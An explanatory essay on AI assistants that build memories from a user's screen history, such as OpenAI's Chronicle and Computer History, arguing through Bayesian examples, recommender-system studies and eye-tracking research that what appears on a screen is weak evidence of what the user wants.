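# Why what appears on a user's screen is weak evidence of what the user wants

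## What a screen-history assistant records and what it guesses

A screen-history assistant is an AI assistant that uses a stored record of what a person has done on a computer. This record, the screen history, contains either screenshots or a log of actions such as clicks and keystrokes. A language model condenses it into notes, which the assistant consults when the person next asks for something. The person can then type "finish the draft from this morning" without explaining which draft. OpenAI released two such assistants in 2026, and researchers have built others that model the user from screenshots.

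A screen-history assistant's notes can be limited to events, such as a file being open or a message being sent, or they can include guesses about what the user was trying to do, prefers or cares about. The guesses are harder to get right because much of what appears on a screen comes from advertisers, websites and colleagues, and the user may ignore it or read it with hostility.

### Half an hour at a desk

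Suppose Ruth works in a city's transport department. On a Tuesday afternoon, she is writing a reply to a newspaper column that attacks the city's new bus lanes. Between two o'clock and half past two, the following things appear on her screen.

1. An advert for running shoes sits beside the column for as long as she has it open. She never looks at it.
2. She plays a short news clip about bus lanes. When it ends, the site starts another clip by itself, about a film star's divorce, which runs silently in a corner of the screen while she types in a different window.
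3. A notification from a food-delivery app offers a discount. She reads it and clicks it away.
4. A colleague, Tom, sends her a link to a laptop he is thinking of buying and asks for her opinion. She opens the link, reads the specifications and answers him.
5. She reads the column twice, slowly, and copies three passages out of it. She thinks that nearly all of it is wrong.
6. She starts to book a hotel for a weekend away, enters her name and the dates, sees the price and gives up the idea. The form stays open in a tab, half filled.

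Exposure means that content appeared on the user's screen, whether or not the user noticed it, so all six items count. Attention means that the user looked at or listened to the content. This excludes the shoe advert and the divorce clip.

Engagement is anything measurable the user does with the content, such as clicking, replying or continuing to watch. Attention and recorded engagement can each occur without the other. Ruth read whole paragraphs of the column closely without copying or clicking anything, so that attention left no trace. The divorce clip played to the end with nobody watching, but a site that counts completed plays would record that as engagement.

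Intent is what the user was trying to bring about at that moment. When Ruth clicked on the notification, she engaged with it as just defined, and her intent was to make it go away. A goal lasts beyond the moment, and several intents may serve it. Getting her reply into print is a goal, and the reading, copying and typing all served it. Ruth opened the laptop page intending to help Tom, but she has no goal of owning a laptop. She had a goal when she began the hotel form and no longer had it two minutes later, though the form in the tab looks the same either way.

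Endorsement means that the user agrees with the content or, on reflection, is glad to have been shown it. It does not belong at the end of the chain, because all the other steps can succeed while the user disagrees with the content. Ruth saw the column, read it, copied from it and needed it for her goal, but she rejects its argument. She is still glad to have read it, since she could hardly have answered it otherwise. From the same ten minutes of screen history, an assistant could note that she "follows the debate about bus lanes", which would be right, or that she "opposes bus lanes", which would be wrong.

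### From the screen to a memory file

The simplest use of a screen history is as an archive. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* describes Recall, a Microsoft feature for Windows PCs, as capturing snapshots of what people do on their machines and making them searchable later. On that description, Recall leaves any judgement about purpose to the person searching. If Ruth searches for the column, Recall can return it without inferring her opinion of it.

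Chronicle went further. OpenAI released it in April 2026 as an opt-in preview feature of Codex, its coding agent, for Pro subscribers on Macs. According to OpenAI's documentation page, *Chronicle*, the user first gave Codex permission to record the screen. Chronicle then saved screen captures in a temporary folder on the computer and periodically started a short-lived Codex session in the background. That session could receive selected frames, text extracted from them by character-recognition software, the times, and the paths of local files from the same stretch of work. It used these to write a summary in Markdown, a plain-text format, and saved it on the user's computer. When the user later gave Codex a task, Codex could load the relevant summaries along with the request.

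The images went to OpenAI's servers for processing, and the company says it did not keep them afterwards unless the law required it. On the user's own machine, Chronicle deleted captures older than six hours while it was running, but it kept the summaries. By evening, nobody could check a summary of the morning against images of the screen it described. If the background session had recorded that Ruth follows celebrity news, that line would have remained after every image of the clip in the corner of her screen was deleted.

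OpenAI wrote that Chronicle would let Codex understand "what you are currently looking at". A screen capture records what the computer displayed, not where the user was looking, but this difference hardly matters for much of Chronicle's work. When a file or chat thread would be more useful than the capture, Codex used the screen history only to identify the source and then opened it directly. If a programmer asks about "that error", Codex mainly needs to know which error was on the screen, and it makes little difference why it was there.

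This matters more when the summaries feed a lasting picture of the user. Chronicle added to a general store of Codex memories, and OpenAI's *Memories* page, which documents the store, lists "stable preferences, recurring workflows" among the things Codex can remember. Recording a stable preference means making a claim about what someone wants over time, which is close to a goal. Codex ordinarily drew such claims from earlier conversations, where the user had told it what to do. An instruction like "always run the tests first" is much better evidence of a preference than a page that happened to be open.

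The documentation also describes two precautions for memories made from conversations. Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while to avoid summarising unfinished work. An optional setting excludes any conversation that used web search or other outside tools. Such precautions are more necessary for a screen history, because it is full of unfinished work and outside text.

### From screenshots to events

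On 13 August 2026 OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* quotes the company as calling it "a rebuilt system rather than a rename". The new system takes no screenshots, records no audio and leaves out private browsing. It logs interaction events, meaning the user's actions. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*, lists clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and app switches, along with context exposed through the macOS accessibility system. Through this system, apps describe their own contents, such as a button's label or the text in a field, so that a screen reader can speak them aloud to a blind user. Other software can request the same descriptions if the user permits it.

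Events become memories in much the same way as before. The ChatGPT app writes events from the apps and websites the user has allowed into files on the Mac. A temporary Codex session then turns them into Markdown memories, with the processing done on OpenAI's servers. According to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*, the event files last up to 48 hours, and OpenAI says it neither retains the events after processing nor trains models on them. The memory files stay on the computer until someone deletes them. When ChatGPT uses a memory to answer a later question, the app sends the memory's text to OpenAI as part of the prompt.

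Computer History is off by default and depends on the separate Memories setting. OpenAI first offered it to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers on Macs outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. On 20 August, OpenAI extended it to those regions for Pro users (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026) and for Business users, whose administrators must enable it first (*ChatGPT Business* release notes, 2026). The general release notes list no further change to the feature up to 30 October 2026. For both systems, OpenAI warns that text on the screen can contain instructions that Codex might follow.

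### One ten-minute entry

In *Hands-On with Computer History*, a reviewer for MacStories, a site that covers Apple software, turned on the feature the day after its launch and found that it produced a new entry every ten minutes. Each entry is a file with a title, a description and a list of the apps in use, followed by a summary paragraph, a list headed "Important non-obvious context about the user", and a detailed chronological account of the period.

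The review reproduces an entry covering ten minutes in which the reviewer was writing the review. In the summary, the user works on a note called computer history.md, consults OpenAI's documentation in Safari, exchanges messages with a colleague (Federico Viticci), checks the ChatGPT settings and queues a screenshot in an image uploader.

The screenshot upload was in the queue when the ten minutes ended, and the summary adds that "no completed upload or copied Markdown image link was observed". This describes only what was logged. The upload may have finished a minute later, in the next entry, or the reviewer may have decided against it. The model was right not to write that the reviewer abandoned the upload.

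For the settings page, the entry combines an observation with a guess. It records that the page was on screen at about 10:08, then describes it as "likely related to the same Computer History article context", which is a guess about why the reviewer had it open. A sentence about the user that an assistant has inferred and stored is called a proposition. Propositions often have a confidence score, but here the word "likely" is used instead.

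The reviewer may have opened the settings to check a detail for the article, which is a sensible guess because the article was about that feature. They may also have wanted to protect their own privacy by excluding another app from collection. The review says they had begun by excluding three password managers and expected that they might add more apps. An event log that holds only "settings open at 10:08" would look the same whether the reviewer had one of these reasons or both.

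Other guesses in the entry are not marked as guesses. The summary describes the user and Viticci exchanging messages, but the list further down records only that a conversation was "briefly active". An exchange requires that somebody wrote something, while a conversation can be active just because its window is in front. The summary also describes the user checking the settings, which implies attention and a purpose, but the list records only that the app showed them. The stronger wording may well be correct here, and typing events could have supported it. But a later Codex session that loads the summary cannot determine from the verb alone whether the log recorded such an act, and the event file that could settle the matter is gone after 48 hours.

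Users can read and delete entries, which is a real safeguard, though perhaps less practical than it sounds. The printed entry is just under 700 words. If that length is typical, eight hours of continuous use would produce 48 entries totaling over 30,000 words, which few people will proofread.

MacStories reports that Codex gave correct and concise answers to questions about events, such as the day's work and the conversation with Viticci. Codex also sent the draft to Viticci properly when asked, but the reviewer had stated that intent, so Codex needed the history at most to identify the file and the conversation. This was one person's experience over a few hours, and the reviewer says it was not a thorough test. It gives some reason to think that the record of events is serviceable, but almost no evidence about whether the assistant can tell why the reviewer did something.

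### What a record of acts adds

The following table applies the two designs, going by the published descriptions, to Ruth's half hour.

| Item | What screenshots can hold | What logged acts can add | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advert | The advert beside the column | No click on it | Whether she looked at it |
| Autoplayed clip | Frames of the clip | A click for the clip about bus lanes, none for the one about the divorce | Whether she watched |
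| Notification | The banner, if a capture falls in those few seconds | The click that dismissed it | Whether she disliked the offer or the interruption |
| Tom's message | The message and the laptop page | The click on the link, the typed reply | For whom she was looking |
| Column | The text of the column | Three uses of the copy shortcut | Whether she agrees |
| Booking form | The half-filled fields | Typing in some fields, no final click | Whether she has dropped the trip, postponed it or booked by phone |

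The added column is an improvement. In a screenshot, a sentence Ruth typed and a sentence an advertiser paid for are both just text, and the model has to tell them apart by layout and content. A keystroke log identifies which words she typed. It also shows that she asked for one video and not the other, which a screenshot of a playing video cannot show.

Inactivity in the log is harder to use. Ruth did nothing to the divorce clip because she was busy elsewhere, but people also touch nothing while watching a lecture closely or reading a long page. The absence of clicks is therefore only modest evidence that nobody was paying attention. The switch may also lose information about layout. A screenshot shows that the clip was small and in a corner, or that the advert sat in a side column, and a model can use that. It is unclear whether the accessibility context preserves it.

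That context also brings back part of the problem that the keystrokes had removed. The documentation quoted by Help Net Security refers to "text and other context" without specifying whose text. Suppose Tom had sent Ruth the message "I need a new laptop by Friday". It appears in her messaging window, and a screen reader would read it aloud to her. If it is recorded without a label for its author, the model has to infer who "I" is from the surrounding context. The obvious remedy is provenance, a record of who or what put each item on the screen. OpenAI advises users to pause collection while they communicate with people who have not expressly consented, as 9to5Mac reports. The advice is meant to protect those people's privacy, but following it would also keep some of their words out of the user's memory files. MacStories doubts that many users will comply.

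A log of what a user does doesn't record why they do it. An admirer quoting the column with approval would have pressed the same copy shortcut three times. Sometimes later entries reveal the reason. Once Ruth types "the author is mistaken about journey times", for example, the log records her attitude in her own words. But the reason may never appear, or it may appear in a different ten-minute entry from the reading, and then the model must connect the two.

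The harm from a wrong guess depends on how the assistant uses it. 9to5Mac reports that ChatGPT may suggest turning a repeated workflow into an automation. Repetition is decent evidence of a routine, and the user's motive hardly matters here, since people are happy to automate chores they hate. The user also sees the suggestion and can decline it, whereas a line in a memory file can enter later prompts without anyone approving it.

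When Ruth typed her name and dates into the hotel booking form, she gave about the clearest sign of a personal want in the whole half hour, but it was out of date within two minutes. An entry written at half past two could state, as carefully as the one about the screenshot, that she had entered the dates and that no completed booking was observed. The file would still be in its folder six weeks later. OpenAI says in its April 2026 announcement, *Codex for (almost) everything*, that Codex can use memory and other context to suggest where to pick up a previous project, and a hotel booking that stops just before the last click looks very much like something to pick up.

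## The probability argument for why seeing says little about wanting

For two minutes, the hotel form in Ruth's browser was good evidence that she wanted a weekend away, but the shoe advert beside the column was never much evidence that she wanted shoes. An item on a screen is good evidence of a goal when it appears much more often for people who have that goal than for people who don't. Probability theory makes this comparison exact, and working through the sums reveals some mistakes that are easy to miss.

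### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 2% gives odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, is simple in this form:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the user has the goal, divided by its probability if the user does not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the user has the goal, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

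In this example, with invented numbers, an assistant has to estimate whether a user, Daniel, wants a hotel in Lisbon. Before it processes today's screen history, the probability is 2%. The table gives the effect of four possible observations, each taken alone.

| Observation | Probability if he wants the hotel | Probability if he does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
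| An advert for Lisbon hotels appears | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | about 6% |
| No such advert appears | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | about 1% |
| He types a search for Lisbon hotels | 0.3 | 0.002 | 150 | about 75% |
| He types no such search | 0.7 | 0.998 | 0.7 | about 1.4% |

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 users like Daniel, 200 want a Lisbon hotel. The advert reaches 120 of them and 1,960 of the 9,800 who don't want one, so only about one in seventeen of the 2,080 people shown the advert wants the hotel. Sixty of the 200 make the search, as do about 20 of the other 9,800, so about three in four searchers want the hotel.

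Among people with the goal, 60% get the advert and only 30% type the search. The search is still much stronger evidence, because almost nobody without the goal types it. An assistant that reasons "people who want a Lisbon hotel usually have this on their screens" ignores the table's other column, which shows how often people who don't want one have it on their screens too.

The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. If Daniel had already told the assistant about a conference in Lisbon, the probability might have started at 50%, and the same advert would have raised it to 75%. That is the figure the search reached from 2%, but here the conference supplies nearly all of the support. (Whether 75% is enough to act on depends on what a mistake would cost.)

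### Ten showings of one advert

Suppose the advert appears ten times during the day. If each showing were a separate piece of evidence, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds by 3 ten times, a factor of 59,049. The odds would rise from 1:49 to about 1,200:1, a probability above 99.9%, even though Daniel had done nothing.

The multiplication is valid only if the showings are independent once we know whether he has the goal, and adverts rarely are. Suppose an advertiser put Daniel on a list on Monday, and that one decision caused all ten showings. The probability of seeing ten is then 0.6 if he wants the hotel and 0.2 if he does not, the same as for one. The ratio for the whole day is 3, and the probability that he wants the hotel stays near 6%. After the first showing, the other nine were certain to appear whether or not Daniel wanted the hotel, so each has a ratio of 1.

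The truth may lie between these cases. Two advertisers who chose him independently would give a ratio of 9 and a probability of about 16%, and four would give a probability of about 62%. An assistant should therefore count decisions, but a screen history mostly records showings. A hotel page that Daniel leaves open all day could appear in dozens of ten-minute entries, though he decided to open it only once. At least one assistant in a field trial grew more confident as the same material recurred.

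Different kinds of evidence can also depend on each other. Advertisers often target people because they have searched, so an advert that appears after Daniel's search may tell the assistant nothing new. If the advert follows every searcher, including one who was looking up prices for a friend, the probability stays at 75%. Multiplying the search's factor of 150 by the advert's factor of 3 would count the same evidence twice and wrongly raise the probability to about 90%. To avoid this, the assistant needs to know the advert's provenance, meaning what caused it to appear.

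### A television left running

People who build recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, faced this problem long before anyone recorded screens. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) used four weeks of channel-tuning records from about 300,000 television set-top boxes. The records showed which programme each box was tuned to, but not whether anyone was awake to watch it.

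Hu and colleagues' central idea was to treat watching time as a measure of confidence. A five-star rating shows how much someone likes a film, but hours of viewing do not, because a person may watch their favourite film once and a tolerable series every week. They therefore split each record into two quantities. The preference, p, is 1 if the box was ever tuned to the programme and 0 if it never was. The confidence, c, is 1 + αr, where r is the number of complete viewings and α is a constant. With α = 40, which worked well for them, an unwatched programme has confidence 1 and a programme watched once has confidence 41. They then fitted their model to all the preferences, penalising errors more heavily where confidence was high.

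This still leaves the set that runs all evening. Someone chose the first programme, but the next four may have played to an empty sofa. Hu and colleagues called this a momentum effect and multiplied the viewing figure for each programme by a discount. For the t-th programme after a change of channel, the discount is

e^−(at − b) / (1 + e^−(at − b)), with a = 2 and b = 6

This leaves the chosen programme with 0.98 of its weight and the next four with 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.02 of theirs.

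The discount probably had less effect in the finished system than these figures suggest. Some boxes had logged hundreds of viewings of one programme, so Hu and colleagues replaced the simple confidence formula with a logarithmic one, c = 1 + α log(1 + r/ε), where ε is one hundred-millionth. A logarithm compresses differences, so if the system applied the discount before the logarithm, as the paper's account implies, the fifth programme kept about 78% of the confidence of the first. The fifth programme's preference value also stayed at 1, so the system still counted the sleeping viewer as liking it.

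Separating preference from confidence did improve predictions. Hu and colleagues ranked all the programmes for each box and checked where the ones it was tuned to the following week fell in the ranking, with 0% being perfect and 50% no better than chance. Their model, with 100 factors (the numbers it uses to describe each user and programme), scored 8.56%. A version that used the viewing figures as preferences scored 13.40%, and a version with preferences but no confidence levels scored 10.49%. They give no separate figures for the momentum discount. The test measures how well the model predicts what the box will be tuned to next week, not what the viewer wants. Hu and colleagues accept this, and write that they see no way to evaluate the real purpose of a recommender without studying and surveying users in depth.

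### Items the user never noticed

The television model gives the same low confidence to every programme a viewer didn't watch, whether they disliked it or had never heard of it. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) adds a hidden variable, called exposure, to separate the two cases. Exposure here means that the user came across the item and could have chosen it, which is closer to noticing the item than to having it on the screen.

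In their model, a click proves that the user noticed the item. The absence of a click could mean that the user noticed it and passed it over, or that they never noticed it at all. The model estimates which is more likely from two things: the general probability μ that the user would notice the item, and the probability f that they would leave it unclicked if they did. (The actual model uses a bell-curve density for f.) The probability that the user noticed an unclicked item is then

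μf / (μf + 1 − μ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that μ is 0.5. If the user's history suggests they would love the item, they would seldom ignore it if they noticed it, so f might be 0.2. Their silence then lowers the probability that they noticed it from 50% to 17%. If the item is of no interest to them, f might be 0.95, and the probability falls only to 49%. Under the model, silence about an apparently appealing item is therefore a sign that the user missed it and only weak evidence of dislike.

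Liang and colleagues describe an indie rock fan who, in the data used to fit their model, had played neither of two very popular songs. The model estimated that she had probably not come across the one by Florence and the Machine, whose music she liked, and that she probably did not care for the one by Katy Perry. The researchers had held back a record of her playing the first song, so the inference about that song was right.

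The gains were small across four datasets. The usual measure was recall in the top 20, roughly the share of a user's held-back items that appeared among the model's first 20 suggestions. Compared with the method of Hu and colleagues, recall rose from 0.128 to 0.139 for bookmarks of scientific papers but fell from 0.122 to 0.118 for visits to restaurants and other venues. Recall for the bookmarks reached 0.144 when the model used the papers' topics to help estimate what each user would come across.

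This method is circular. It infers whether a user noticed something from its estimate of what they like, then uses that inference to refine the estimate. If an assistant using this method wrongly infers that Daniel wants hotels in Lisbon, it can treat every hotel he ignores as one he didn't notice. Liang and colleagues tested the recommendations but had no record of what anyone had looked at, so they couldn't directly check the inferences about what users noticed.

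Screen histories would help somewhat, because recommender logs often don't record even what reached the screen. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news service, had lists of the articles recommended to each user each day but could not verify that the articles had come into view. A screenshot would show whether they had, leaving attention as the hidden variable.

### Watching through a keyhole

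Some observations have high likelihood ratios because the user made them informative on purpose. When Ruth types "finish the draft from this morning", she chooses words that would be odd if she wanted anything else. Her reading a column may also give clues to her goals, but she isn't reading it to communicate them.

Research on plan recognition, the task of working out what someone is trying to do from a few of their actions, distinguishes two cases. In intended recognition, the person acts so that the observer will understand. In keyhole recognition, the observer watches while the person does something else, perhaps unaware of being watched. Kautz, in *Plan Recognition*, credits the terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen. Their paper *Beyond question answering* (1982) notes that people expect a computer to respond to goals and plans they have not stated, but it is describing people who have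 addressed the computer by asking it a question.

Some of what a screen-history assistant sees, such as reading, scrolling and open tabs, isn't meant to communicate anything. Daniel did phrase his search to be understood, but by a search engine rather than the assistant. This partly explains why a search is much more informative than an advert but less informative than an instruction. Daniel had no reason to tell the search engine that the hotel was for his sister, but he would probably have mentioned it to an assistant he was asking to make the booking.

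Interpreting keyhole evidence requires a theory of how people act. A common approach is Bayesian inverse planning, which *AutoToM* (2025) describes as a model of how observers infer beliefs and goals from behaviour. The method starts with a forward model of how someone with given beliefs and goals would act, then uses Bayes' rule to find which beliefs and goals best explain what the person did. The forward model supplies the likelihoods, like the 0.3 and 0.002 in the Lisbon example. If it misdescribes how the person turns wants into actions, the conclusions will be wrong even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

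### Why any preference can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not reveal how someone turns wants into actions. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a person's reward function, a score for each action in each situation, from what the person does.

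In this argument, the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than any screen history contains. This full description of behavior is called the person's policy. Two parts together explain the policy: the reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward function into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases.

The observer sees only the policy that the planner and the reward function produce together. Any reward function is compatible with that policy, because one can always pick a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it is given. So the same complete record of behavior could come from someone who wants nothing and acts by reflex, a perfectly rational person who wants what they do at each moment, or a perfectly perverse person who wants the opposite.

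Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists generally do, does not single out the sensible one. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The absurd explanations are among the shortest, since each needs only a few extra lines once the program contains the policy. A sensible explanation must also describe human irrationality in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Worse, reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation produces another that is about equally simple and fits all the same behaviour, but in which the person wants the opposite of everything.

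The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the result about simplicity holds only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper defines. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are complex, and they support this with informal arguments. The basic result, that behaviour fits any reward function if the planner can be chosen freely, doesn't depend on the choice of language or on the conjecture.

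In the Lisbon example, the ratio of 150 depended on an unstated assumption that people tend to search for things they want. If someone reliably searched for what they wanted least, the same search would be evidence against the goal. We all rule this out for Daniel because of what we already assume about people, not because of anything in his search log. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that humans judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so humans must share such assumptions.

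The perverse searcher is an implausible example, but reasonable people can disagree about why Ruth stopped when she saw the price of the hotel. She may have judged that the weekend was not worth the money. Or she may want the weekend very much but tend to flinch at large payments, in which case she would welcome a reminder next week. The two explanations give her different goals and different planners, but both predict the half-filled form.

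### Impulses and considered preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a case where the ambiguity is realistic and common. They begin with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

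Their model describes someone working through a feed of posts or videos. After each item, there is a probability p that impulse carries the person straight on to the next item. Otherwise they stop to consider whether to stay. There is also a probability q, after each item, that their considered self still wants more. While that lasts, each item is worth v to them on average, and it always costs them W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The expected length of a session, in items, is

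1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net benefit to the considered self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the person stays away. In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session the person wanted, and the second covers the part when they stayed only on impulse.

Suppose v is 6 and W is 1. Mina has q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, so on average she sees 10 items that she wants and then 1 that she does not. Joe has q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, so he averages 2 items that he wants and then 9 that he does not. Both average 11 items, but Mina's net gain is 49 and Joe's is only 1. Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so in this model nobody could tell Mina from Joe by session length, however much data they had.

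Kleinberg and colleagues describe a practical problem for a platform that sincerely wants to please its users. If it changes its content and sessions grow longer, the content may have become more valuable or just harder to put down. Sessions can also lengthen because people take longer to get what they came for, as when a series of instructional videos replaces one short one. This last explanation seems more relevant to office work. For example, an hour on a help page may mean great interest in the topic or a failure to find the answer.

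This simple theoretical model assumes that each item is an independent draw and that the platform observes only how long people stay. Real logs also contain likes, replies and return visits, which carry more information. The model also treats the considered self as the person's real self. Many people would agree, but this is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must supply. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that the problem is general, because behavioural signals on busy platforms disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions.

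### Would more data and better models close the gap?

Someone who builds these assistants might object that this describes only early, crude systems, and that an assistant with a far better model should surely work out what a person wants after watching them for a year. Much of this objection is right.

Many of the unknowns in the Lisbon example can be estimated from data. With records from enough people, a company could measure how often the advert and the search appear among those who later booked and those who didn't. A year of Daniel's history would also improve the starting probability, which should be higher than 2% in March for someone who goes to Lisbon every spring. Some of the difficulty is computational. *MindZero* (2026), which tries to infer a user's goals while the user is still acting, notes that the Bayesian calculation can be intractable in realistic settings, because there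 are endless possible mental states and it takes a lot of computation to work out how likely each action would be under each of them. Better methods can reduce that computation.

But measuring weak evidence more precisely does not make it stronger. If a company studied a million people and found that the advert's true ratio was 3.04, Daniel's probability would still be about 6%. More evidence of the same kind helps only if it is independent, and a longer recording often is not. This may have happened in the television study, where Hu and colleagues expected better predictions for heavy viewers because they had more data about them. Apart from boxes with almost no history, accuracy was much the same in every group. They suggest that several people shared the busiest boxes, in which case more hours of viewing gave them more information about the household but did not show which member wanted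 what.

Ambiguity is a harder limit because collecting more records doesn't help when two explanations of a user predict exactly the same ones. Every possible record is then equally probable under both explanations, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and even a million records leave the odds unchanged. This happens with Mina and Joe if the assistant sees only session lengths, and with Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner no matter what the assistant sees the person do. By contrast, a dozen independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would overcome almost any doubt. An assistant can therefore narrow a gap in its knowledge only if it can collect records that are more probable under one explanation than under the other.

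Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish their problem from two milder kinds of ambiguity. The first is harmless because doubling every reward doesn't change what the person should do. Most of the remaining ambiguity can be resolved by watching the person in enough different environments, if they are known to act optimally. Observing them in varied environments stops being enough only when their rationality is unknown.

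*Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the failure of algorithms on real platforms to reflect people's preferences "is not technological". The algorithms are accurate, but they learn from choices that psychological biases have shaped, so better predictions reproduce those biases. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The more accurately it predicts that its owner will eat biscuits at midnight, the more reliably it keeps them in stock.

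The best version of the objection is about language models. These learn from a huge amount of human writing, in which people explain what they want, confess to habits they regret and speculate about each other's motives. A language model probably picks up many of the assumptions humans share, including that people search for what they want and often regret eating crisps. If so, it can infer what a user wants roughly as well as a sensible human observer could, and much better than the theorem's observer, who assumes nothing.

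This seems right, so the theorem is no reason to think inference from a screen is hopeless. But it does mean that much of the conclusion comes from assumptions that can't be tested against the screen history. Human judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and people, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, and sometimes within one person from one conversation to the next. A model that had learned the average judgement could be confidently wrong about Ruth and the hotel, and a longer log of abandoned forms might not reveal the error.

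Removing an ambiguity requires either an observation that the rival explanations predict differently or an assumption strong enough to rule one of them out. One such observation is how Mina and Joe behave when circumstances change. In the model, if the value of their time elsewhere rose by a tenth, Joe would stay away completely, while Mina would hardly change her behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest surveys. In the same invented example, after sessions of 20 items Mina would on average be about 92 ahead and Joe about 6 behind, although both would be ahead after 5 items. A brief question at the end of long sessions could therefore distinguish them when session lengths could not, provided that they answered honestly and knew how they felt.

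An assistant does not need such an answer about everything. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020), which describes a system implemented on Twitter, shows how one trustworthy signal can help interpret many doubtful ones. If the designers know how likely a user is to value an item given that signal, they can estimate what the other signals mean, under the assumptions of their statistical model. Somebody has to establish that likelihood by other means, since the activity log alone does not contain it.

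The obvious way to get new evidence about the Lisbon hotel is to ask Daniel whether he wants the room. Few people would say they want a hotel room they don't want, so a yes would have a high likelihood ratio. He could also say whether the room is for him or for his sister, which no number of searches could settle. Treating his reply as sincere is still an assumption about how he puts what he wants into words, but most people would accept it more readily than the assumption that he wants whatever his screen has shown him.

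## Eye-tracking experiments on what is displayed and what is looked at

An eye tracker would show whether Ruth looked at the shoe advert beside the column, which neither a screenshot nor an event log could do. For more than twenty years researchers have used eye trackers to compare what a screen displays with what people look at, mostly on pages with adverts and on lists of search results.

### From a camera to a fixation

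A common kind of eye tracker films the eye and locates the centre of the pupil and a reflection of light on the cornea, the eye's clear front surface. Their relative positions change as the eye turns. Before the session, the participant looks at a few known points on the screen so that the software can match eye positions to places on the screen. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues used a tracker of this kind to study students searching with Google. They analysed the same experiments more fully in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007).

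When someone looks at a page, the eye rests on one spot for roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds, which researchers call a fixation, and then jumps to another in 40 to 50 milliseconds. People take in most information during fixations and probably very little during the jumps. To decide whether someone had looked at an item, Joachims and colleagues drew a zone around it and counted it as viewed if at least one fixation fell inside. This is a low threshold, since a quarter of a second is enough for a glance but not for reading a sentence.

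The measurements also contain errors. Joachims and colleagues recruited 34 students for their first experiment but got full recordings from only 29, partly because the tracker could not be calibrated precisely for everyone. Even in those recordings, the tracker detected no look at the top search result before about 9% of the clicks on it. The researchers attribute this to the tracker's limited accuracy and perhaps to peripheral vision.

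A fixation shows where the eye was pointing, which is good evidence of attention but much weaker evidence of thought. A columnist for Search Engine Land, a trade site about search marketing, describes a test in which almost everyone looked at an advert and spent 10 to 15% of their time on the page looking at it. Few remembered seeing an advert, and almost nobody could name the brand. This is only an anecdote, and people may notice something and forget it a few minutes later, but it does show that people can look at something and not remember it. Fixations are no better evidence of endorsement than Ruth's copying from the column.

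### Banner blindness

Banner blindness is the tendency to ignore adverts on a web page, even conspicuous ones. *Text Advertising Blindness* credits Benway with reporting in 1998 that people also skip other elements that resemble banners. A website's own announcement can therefore go unread if it looks like an advert.

Banners seem to hinder people even when they ignore them. Burke, Hornof and colleagues (2005), in *High-cost banner blindness*, found that people searched a page less well when it contained banners, felt the task was more work, and then forgot the banners. An advert can therefore change what a user does without interesting them. For instance, if it slows them down, they stay on the page longer, and an assistant could mistake the extra time for interest.

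Much of the early evidence for banner blindness was indirect. People could not remember adverts, so researchers concluded that they had avoided looking at them. Hervet, Guérard and colleagues (2011), in *Is banner blindness genuine?*, objected that these people might have looked at the adverts and forgotten them, and used an eye tracker to find out. According to Jarrett (2011), in *Are we really blind to Internet banners?*, thirty-two participants read eight web pages about choosing a digital camera. The third, fourth, seventh and eighth pages had a small text advert for an invented brand to the right of the article. The adverts were related to cameras for half the participants and unrelated for the rest.

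Most participants (82%) looked at one or more of the adverts. But each participant had four chances to look, and they looked in only 37% of the 128 cases. These figures are consistent, because if everyone had a 37% chance of looking at each advert, independently of the others, about 84% of people would look at one or more of the four. The 37% figure is the relevant one for an assistant interpreting one advert on one page, and it means that most adverts on the screen went unseen.

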